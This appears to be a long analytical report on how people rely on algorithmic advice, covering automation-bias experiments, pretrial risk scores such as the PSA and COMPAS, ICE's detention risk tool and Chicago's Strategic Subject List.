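Recruitment is one obstacle to further work. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, relied on twelve retired Dutch officers because serving ones hesitated to take part during the debate over the European Union's AI Act. In Britain, the College of Policing advertises an online experiment in which police and intelligence staff assess an ambiguous counter-terrorism case. The researchers want at least 120 responses, or about 24 for each of five versions of the survey, which is enough to detect only large differences between the versions.

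### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used a military task in their survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The description of the adviser also varied, from extensively tested to still in training.

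Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to be impressed by it but not enough to recognise its limits. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance peaked at 25% for people with modest scores and fell to 16% for those at the top.

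The pattern fits their theory, but the two ends of the range differ by only a few percentage points, and few participants had a strong background in AI. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the 16% is an estimate for a very unusual group.

Like the acceptance rate, a change of answer is a poor measure of overreliance, because the advice may have been right. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with a stronger AI background used the advice better. Of the changes in this group that made a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, the share that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

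Many participants may have had little basis for judging the advice. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, while guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. But the advice in this survey was wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser supposedly was. On a question with two possible answers, that is no better than guessing, and participants could not discover this because they got no feedback after the practice rounds.

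### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in those rounds participants could check every feature of the aircraft against a guide.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right, which were about half of the total. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8.3% of the time and the civilians about 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice results, AI background and trust in AI.

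These rates leave out some harmful advice. If a participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it, there was no correct answer to switch from, so the round did not count as automation bias. During practice, the cadets got 77% right and the civilians 52%. If the cadets were also that much better in the test, they had fewer such rounds and more correct answers that bad advice could change. The real gap between the groups would then be larger than the published one.

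Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The numbers do not support this, because the measure counts every round in which the advice was right and the participant did not switch, even if the participant's first answer was already right. Each of the 702 civilians did five easier rounds, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 rounds with advice. The published total is 1,592, so the analysis cannot have been limited to rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant. The rate at which either group refused advice that would have corrected a mistake remains unknown.

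The lower rate of switching to wrong advice is better evidence, and it is a rare direct measurement from people in military training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education explains it, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more skeptical that it is more accurate than people. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not, whereas the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

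However, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian. Other differences between the groups may have mattered more. The cadets all attended one selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. The civilians' practice results were also close to guessing, so some may not have understood the task or tried very hard.

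Kahn and colleagues point out that good individual judgment would not protect an army that orders its staff to rely on the software. Patriot crews in 2003 were instructed, through their training and procedures, to trust the system. A cadet alone at a screen has no such instruction and is free to accept or refuse advice.

### Correcting an AI's figures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that effort and attitudes affect automation bias. For this experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans who do small online jobs for pay. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to say whether the figure beside each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct.

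Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This small amount of extra work led them to accept more wrong figures. The safety report mentions this result but not that the same participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was therefore no worse (68%, against 66% for those who did not have to type anything). Agencies that require officials to justify in writing any departure from a score may similarly discourage both good and bad overrides, and whether this does harm depends on which kind is more common.

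Attitudes made a clearer difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and scepticism helps when most suggestions are wrong. With a system that errs once in twenty cases, the same scepticism could easily do more harm than good.

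Participants also missed errors that they did not know how to recognise. They caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. They could have checked these rules, which were at the bottom of each screen. An official who has the relevant regulation on file but does not understand it is in a similar position.

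### Caseworkers and a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how advice in the style of a language model affected the answers of 125 caseworkers. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average and worked at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, helping people apply for public benefits but not deciding the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about who qualifies for food aid in California and what applicants must report. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across participants.

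On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38% correctly. A right suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%. The harm was greatest on the easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%. Roughly three in five of the caseworkers who would have answered these correctly on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. This is close to a direct measure of overreliance, because the control group shows how often caseworkers answer correctly without help, but it rests on only four easy questions.

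The same caseworkers also made too little use of good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly, though they could have scored 100% by copying it. Caseworkers could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was; the correlation between its actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. A general warning to trust the chatbot less would probably have led them to reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. As in the cockpit experiments, the aid was still useful overall, and even the group with the least accurate chatbots scored 57%, compared with 49% for the control group.

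Police forces already use chatbots in decisions that restrict people's freedom. West Midlands Police in England used Microsoft Copilot in deciding to stop fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from travelling to a match in Birmingham in November 2025. A House of Commons committee later criticised serious failings in how the force had used Copilot, according to the University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026).

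### Stakes, time pressure and repeated use

Random assignment makes comparisons within these experiments trustworthy. If two groups differ only in whether a score came from an algorithm, any difference in results too large to be chance must be due to the score's source. The percentages are much less likely to hold in a court or a police station, where mistakes have consequences and officials use the same system for years.

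People with nothing at stake may accept advice to finish sooner, which would exaggerate overreliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. But professionals can still be misled. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, when the AI was wrong, professional tutors who saw only its answer were also wrong 66% of the time, compared with about 76% for online participants.

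Small payments are a poor substitute for the stakes of real decisions. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy and found that it had no effect, but the bonus was only 75 pence and went only to the top tenth.

Real consequences can also make officials more likely to follow the software. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score may face public anger if the defendant commits a crime, whereas participants in the Dutch studies could ignore the score without answering to anyone. Their low rate of deference is therefore not evidence against the claim that agencies make overriding the software risky.

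The Dutch studies also placed the written report next to the score, so participants could discount the report but could hardly miss it. An official with a long queue of cases may never open the file that contradicts the software, and an experiment that puts all the evidence on one screen cannot detect this. A countdown does not reproduce the pressure of a long queue either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the experiment with pathologists described earlier, used a time limit but acknowledges in its discussion that doctors usually run short of time because they have too many cases.

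Repeated use could change behaviour in either direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors defer to automation partly because they have long worked with reliable systems, and that officials may come to do the same, but their own participants each made only one decision. In longer experiments, which were still very short, behaviour changed little. The caseworkers agreed with their chatbot about as often at the end of 45 questions as at the beginning. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants' later answers did not depend on whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. In a 14-week trial of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, but it is unclear from that decline whether the people who kept using it checked its answers. American judges have worked with risk scores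 for much longer, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies that found frequent overrides.

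## Risk scores in decisions to detain: American courts and immigration officers

American judges often override risk scores, and in the two states where researchers followed judges for years, the scores' influence faded. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also decide whether to detain or release people, but they almost never override software that recommends detention. Judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors who can reverse them, and ICE repeatedly rewrote its software to recommend what its staff and leaders already wanted. These facts explain the difference better than trust in the software does.

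### How nine facts become a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score for pretrial hearings, where a judge decides on what terms a defendant can be released before trial. Its developers drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), it uses nine facts about age, the current charge and the defendant's record, and leaves out race, ethnicity and geography. The weights are public, so anyone can calculate the score by hand.

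| Fact about the defendant | Points for missing court | Points for a new crime | Points for a new violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Current offence is violent | 0 | 0 | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge was already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Earlier violent convictions | 0 | 1 (2 for three or more) | 1 (2 for three or more) |
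| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 (4 for two or more) | 1 (2 for two or more) | 0 |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 | 0 |

*One point in total, whether the defendant has one kind of conviction or both.

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. He has one misdemeanour conviction, has never served a sentence, and missed a hearing three years ago. The PSA gives him two points for the risk of missing court, three for the risk of a new crime (two of them for his age) and one for the risk of violence. *PSA Scoring Grids*, published by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, converts the first two totals to scales that run from 1 to 6. He scores 3 on both, and he gets no violence flag because that requires at least four points. At 23, he would have scored 2 for a new crime. A 20-year-old with the same record whose current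 offence was violent would have had four points for violence, and so a flag.

To turn these scores into a recommendation for the judge, each local court system first writes a matrix that matches them to conditions of release, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. The recommendation depends on how much risk local officials will accept as well as on the data-based prediction, so two counties can give the same shoplifter different recommendations.

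The weights are public, which addresses part of O'Neil's complaint about secret formulas. Benjamin's objection still applies, because convictions and pending charges partly reflect where the police have looked for crime.

### What the accuracy figures mean

In *Man and machine*, Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found accuracy of 0.64 to 0.73 AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released defendant who reoffended than to a randomly chosen one who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would produce 0.5 and a perfect tool 1, so these tools rank such a pair correctly about two times in three.

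A risk score with an AUC of 0.70 gives useful information about a group but is weak evidence about one person. Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released, and a judge detains the 250 with the highest scores. If scores follow bell curves of the same width for defendants who would reoffend and those who would not, about 110 of those detained would have reoffended and about 140, more than half, would not. If the judge instead detained 250 people at random, about 63 of them would have reoffended.

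The AUC does not depend on where officials draw the line between low and high risk, so they cannot use it to choose that line. It also does not measure whether one in ten people with a stated risk of 10% reoffends. Few studies check this, according to *Man and machine*.

### COMPAS and the dispute over racial error rates

The most famous argument about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that rates defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

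Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own data largely supported this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides were right about the numbers, because the two kinds of fairness conflict when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 30 will reoffend. In each group it catches 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it marks as dangerous do reoffend. It marks 50 people in the first group, 30 correctly and 20 wrongly, and 30 in the second, 18 correctly and 12 wrongly. It therefore wrongly marks 40% of the people in the first group who would not reoffend (20 of 50), but only 17% in the second (12 of 70). No adjustment can equalise these false alarm rates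 while keeping the other two rates equal, unless the groups reoffend equally often or the tool makes no mistakes.

A court therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. A score that is equally reliable for both races does little for a harmless defendant who is in jail. But if a score of 7 meant one thing for Black defendants and another for white ones, a judge who knew this would have reason to read it differently by race.

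ProPublica measured the tool's errors but not how those errors affected judges' decisions. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a judge's reference to a score the same year, in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police linked the car to a shooting. At sentencing, the judge mentioned his high COMPAS score and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its formula secret.

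The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider COMPAS but may not let it determine a sentence, and that reports containing the score must carry written warnings. The warnings must cover the secret formula, the use of data about groups, and studies that question how the tool classifies minority offenders. The court accepted the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But judges, like the pilots who responded to a false fire alert, may not know how much a machine's output has influenced them. The written warnings may not help much, since a lecture on automation bias made no significant difference in Skitka's cockpit experiments.

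### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, also in Wisconsin, directly tested a score's influence on judges. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail, which a defendant has to deposit before leaving jail, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Researchers had a PSA recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The percentages below come from their case counts.

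| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The 75.5% agreement rate is weak evidence of deference, because the judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. Showing the PSA added only 5.6 percentage points. (*Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, which is closer to the rate for cases where it was not shown.) Even after seeing the PSA recommend cash bail, the judge decided against it in 48% of cases.

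Courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on randomisation to find out whether the score improved decisions. Suppose each half of the trial contains 100 people who would miss court if they received a signature bond. The judge gives signature bonds to 60 of them in one half and 70 in the other, and the court can count those absences. The judge must then have set cash bail for 40 such people in the first half and 30 in the second. The researchers don't need to know the total, because the difference is ten whatever the total is, as long as it is the same in both halves.

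Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors, whether they counted missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes. The result was similar for white and non-white defendants and for men and women. When errors were measured by missed hearings or new violent crimes, following the PSA mechanically would have produced more wrong decisions than the judge made, mainly by setting cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

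The data are interim, and the researchers present the analysis as an illustration of their method. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), also found little overall effect and no substantial change in racial differences. But it found some sign that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, effects that could offset each other in the average.

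### Kentucky and Virginia

Larger, statewide studies suggest that judges respond to a new score at first but that the effect fades. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. It set release without a cash deposit as the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. The economist Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases in her 2018 article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants who went free rose only slightly, and the changes eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed hearings and crimes by released defendants also rose.

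In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, the economist Alex Albright studied how race affected judges' use of risk scores in the same state. Judges were more likely to override the lenient default for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white defendant with the same score. Judges in whiter counties also followed the new default more often than judges elsewhere. A law that treated defendants with equal scores the same way could therefore widen the racial gap across the state.

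Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 that recommends which offenders can safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges rejected 57% of recommendations to divert an offender from prison and 27% of recommendations against diversion. According to *Man and machine*, age, marital status and employment predicted lenient departures from the tool's advice, while Black offenders received longer sentences than the advice implied. The tool's influence fell over time, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc feared that a reliable system's influence would grow as officials became used to it.

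The racial results in both states resemble selective adherence, and they are stronger evidence than the Dutch surveys because the decisions were real. Still, judges see things the data omit, such as a defendant's manner or a detail in the police report, and some of these may differ by race without the judge reacting to race itself. More human discretion, the usual remedy for biased software, would not necessarily have protected Black defendants in these courts, because they lost out when judges used their discretion to reject lenient advice.

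### Could an algorithm do better than judges?

Whether frequent overrides are good depends on whether judges or algorithms predict better. In the best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used bail cases from New York City. They trained a machine learning model, more complex than the PSA, to predict mainly who would fail to appear in court.

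They too could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The city's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. A strict judge jails some people whom a lenient judge would have released, and the behaviour of the defendants whom lenient judges released shows roughly what those people would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers could only test a range of assumptions.

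Their simulation found that the algorithm could cut crime (chiefly missed hearings) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. Either policy could also reduce racial disparities. Judges typically erred by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and by treating low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. Strict judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants.

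*Man and machine* reports that a model trained to imitate judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves. This is hard to explain unless judges are inconsistent. The model had learned their general policy without the variation from one case to the next. The result supports the argument of *Noise* that even crude rules can improve on discretion.

In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the judge outperformed the PSA. The two findings are compatible because Kleinberg and colleagues built a stronger model for a different city, and the gains they reported depend on courts following its recommendations. Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the same New York data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction errors. Replacing those judges' mistaken decisions helped, but whether it was better to replace every decision depended on how people value the different kinds of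 error.

Research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges suggests why some overrides are better than others. Some of the judges did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not fully take into account. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict how defendants would behave before trial.

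### How far this evidence counts against the critics

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is a serious objection to the claim that judges follow wrong outputs when they could know better. Judges often reject the scores, and anyone who blames a score for mass detention has to explain why.

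The Dane County figures give a rough upper limit on overreliance. If seeing the PSA never pushed the judge away from its advice, it changed the decision in about 5.6% of cases (between 2% and 10%, allowing for chance). Overreliance cannot have been more common than that, because the judge would have decided the remaining cases the same way alone. The rate could be higher among cases where the PSA's recommendation was wrong, but no study of judges measures that directly.

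"Modest" fairly describes the results of the best studies, but not so much those of the rest. *Man and machine* also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of the people affected would otherwise have gone to jail, that ratio implies that about 39% would go to jail when the tools are used, which is a large drop. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reasonably give them little weight.

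The frequent overrides also do not show that judges reason independently, because a judge can ignore a score and defer to someone else. A 1975 study found that judges who said they considered many factors when setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

These studies are also of little help in understanding institutions that use a score to shield their decisions from criticism. Kentucky judges departed from the default even though they had to give a reason, which suggests that such a rule has little force when nobody reviews the reasons. Judges also have unusual protection from their superiors. Agency officers lack that protection, so research on courts is a poor guide to how they respond to scores.

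### ICE's Risk Classification Assessment

ICE began using its own risk tool, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), in 2012 and extended it nationwide in 2013. The RCA recommends what to do with a person after an arrest, so it is separate from the face recognition app that agents use to identify people. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) call it the largest risk assessment tool in the country. They obtained its scoring rules from the government through a lawsuit.

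The RCA combines ratings of flight risk and danger to the public. The danger rating depends partly on points for particular criminal offences. The RCA also takes into account vulnerabilities, such as poor health or responsibility for a child, that would make detention especially harmful. An officer asks dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The software originally gave one of four results: detention without bond, detention with the possibility of bond, release, or referral to a supervisor. An officer and then a supervisor could accept or reject the result.

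Officials promised the tool would make detention more uniform and reserve it for people who posed a risk. Reformers hoped it would reduce the number of people in custody. But ICE still detained 80% of the people it arrested in the 2013 fiscal year, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can’t Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015). The law required detention for many of them, whatever their score. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), which audits ICE's parent department, judged the tool time-consuming and ineffective at determining whom to release.

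Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that immigration officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The next table compares the officers with the two groups of judges.

| Who decided | Rejected a lenient recommendation | Rejected a harsh recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County judge shown the PSA | 11% | 48% |
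| Virginia sentencing judges | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |

The ICE officers followed the tool when it recommended what they were already inclined to do, whereas people who trusted it would follow it whether its recommendations were harsh or lenient. Judges in Virginia showed the same tendency but still rejected more than a quarter of the harsh recommendations, and Hausman knows of no court where judges almost never rejected them.

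ICE then changed the tool to match its staff's judgment, the reverse of the usual account of automation bias, in which people adjust their judgment to the software. Evans and Koulish report that during the national launch, supervisors learned they could override the tool on the basis of existing local policy. To reduce the number of overrides, ICE later changed the points for some offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so that traits which had counted as low risk now counted as moderate. *The Human Factor* reports a matching statistical pattern: the more officers' rate of dissent differed between low-risk and high-risk cases, the more punitive the next version of the scoring became.

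### The end of the recommendation to release

The tool's bond option disappeared in 2015, according to records described by The Intercept (2020), and on 5 June 2017 ICE removed the recommendation to release. ICE also reduced referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it wanted to align the tool with President Trump's executive order against "catch and release". No new research on flight or crime prompted the change. A spokesman for ICE pointed out that its personnel could still override the software.

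Hausman measured the effect by comparing decisions just before and just after the change. The people whom ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed overnight, so a sudden shift in outcomes probably comes from the software. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, although the tool now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

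This result suggests that the tool did more than reflect what officers wanted. Some officers released people when the software recommended it and detained similar people once it stopped recommending release, without adjusting for the tool's reduced ability to distinguish between cases. Hausman takes this as a sign that lower-level officials do little to calibrate their reliance on an algorithm. He also notes that Albright's work on bail found that changes in recommendations had large effects on judges' decisions.

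Obedience explains the pattern better than faith in the tool's predictions. Before June 2017, an officer who wanted to release someone could point to the tool's recommendation. Afterwards, the officer had to override the tool and persuade a supervisor who was increasingly likely to refuse, so an officer who thought the score worthless could still detain. Hausman's data cannot separate belief from obedience, and he suggests only that officers' lack of independence might explain why they were almost never willing to override the tool to release someone. He also had no demographic data, so he could not test whether officers followed the tool differently for different nationalities.

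Events in New York fit the same explanation. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* finds that officers there began departing from the tool and detaining low-risk people across the board in February 2017, four months before the software changed. The June change then made their practice official. Nationally, the number of people without a criminal history whom ICE booked into detention tripled between 2016 and 2017 to more than 43,000, according to Reuters figures cited by the New York Civil Liberties Union. That increase also reflects whom ICE chose to arrest, so the tool can account for only part of it.

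The NYCLU sued for the tool's records in 2018. It sued again in 2020, in *Velesaca v. Decker*, arguing that ICE's New York office had adopted an unlawful policy of releasing almost nobody. In May 2020, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered the office to stop applying that policy and to assess people individually. The plaintiffs were challenging the policy behind the recommendations, so a more accurate score would not have satisfied them.

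Evans and Koulish argue that the RCA gave "a veneer of risk to a tool of punishment". Their argument resembles Porter's account of numbers as a defence against outsiders, but ICE, unlike the Army Corps of Engineers, did not have to explain its methods in public. The agency could describe each detention as the result of an individual risk assessment while controlling what the assessment could recommend.

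### Detention without a score

Later audits show that the detention system depended little on the tool. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, a summary of a 2024 inspector general's report, states that ICE carried out no assessment for 79,977 of 244,376 detained people (33%) in the 2023 fiscal year. The New York and Newark offices completed every required assessment, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in areas such as Houston told the auditors that each office could "do things their way".

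Where officers did use the RCA, they continued to follow its recommendations to detain. Over two years they released 11,754 of the 339,478 people for whom it recommended detention, or about 3.5%. The software had rated 11,608 of those released as a high flight risk but only 328 as a high risk to public safety. The inspector general criticised ICE for failing to justify 71% of a sample of these releases. It is sensible to ask why an agency freed someone it considered dangerous, but an officer who reads such an audit also learns that releasing a person against the software's advice requires an explanation. This gives officers an incentive to detain whether or not the advice is sound.

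In 2025 the government ended individual detention decisions for a large group of immigrants. An ICE memo of 8 July, described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*, orders detention without a bond hearing for everyone the department classes as an "applicant for admission", including many people who have lived in the United States for years. They can be released only on parole, which is discretionary. ICE also stopped issuing them the form that notifies a person of a custody decision.

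It is unclear how often officers still complete the RCA for these people. *Detained by Design* (Khanal, 2026) warns about risk algorithms in humanitarian immigration cases, but a low score cannot lead to ordinary release or bond for anyone under the 2025 policy. Detention has continued on a large scale. *From Courthouse Arrests to ‘Re-Detentions,’ ICE’s Tactics Test Legal Limits* (Lartey, 2026) reports that ICE made a record 491,000 arrests in the 2026 fiscal year.

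Hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the Trump administration's mandatory detention policy (Villagran, 2026, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*). In April 2026 a federal appeals court in New York also rejected it, calling it the "broadest mass-detention-without-bond mandate in our Nation's history" (Montoya-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). The Supreme Court agreed on 1 October to review the policy (CBS News, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*). If the government loses, officers will again have to decide case by case whom to hold, and ICE will again control what its software can recommend.

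## Police lists and stops based on predictions: Chicago and after

Courts and ICE apply risk scores to people whom officers have arrested. Police also use predictions before an arrest, to decide whom to visit, where to patrol and which cars to stop. Chicago's police scored about 400,000 people for their risk of involvement in a shooting, but gave commanders little guidance on what the scores meant or how to use them. There is little evidence that officers deferred to the scores, and better evidence that they misunderstood them. The police say that they searched a list of likely victims for suspects.

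### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The first version of the list, which the Chicago Police Department tried out in 2013, estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology based the estimate on the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims, and the number of victims who had been arrested with one of the subject's fellow arrestees. The model covered five years and gave recent arrests more weight. Each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. Some people's estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public. These estimates probably reflected the formula more than real danger, so the researchers capped the scores at "500+".

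Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The police had planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters revised the selection by hand and ended with 426 people. District commanders had to decide what to do about them. In seven of the 22 districts, officers went to find the listed people, usually at home. Ten districts told officers to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, and five did some of both. At the meetings where commanders answer to their superiors for crime in their districts, the list did not come up in more than two-thirds of the presentations.

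Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, learned he was on the list when an officer arrived unannounced and warned him against committing further crimes, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

To measure the list's effect, Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on it with similar people who were not, some of whom had equally high scores. Over the following year, being on the list made no significant difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on it. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have a recorded encounter with the police, though officers may just have recorded more of their encounters with them. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall.

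People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This figure rests on nine arrests of listed people and five in the matched group. It was the only significant result among five outcomes, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for testing all five. The result is more plausible given the police's explanation that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues think this may have helped police identify more perpetrators, but the study did not track whether the arrests led to convictions.

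The first model predicted who would be killed, so an officer who used it to find a gunman was misinterpreting its score. An acceptance rate cannot reveal this kind of mistake, because the score itself may be accurate.

### What the inspector general found

The police were already using the fifth version by the time RAND published its evaluation of the first. Nobody evaluated versions two to five, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The later models estimated a person's risk of being the victim or the offender in a shooting. They used the person's age at the latest arrest, any trend in involvement in crime, past injuries from shootings and assaults, and arrests for violence and weapons offences. The fifth version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation.

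Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, whatever the offence, and by July 2018, 399,412 people had one. Gunshot victims with no arrests received no score, so the model left out some of the people most obviously in danger. It also counted an arrest as if it proved guilt, so a person acquitted in court kept the higher score that came from the arrest.

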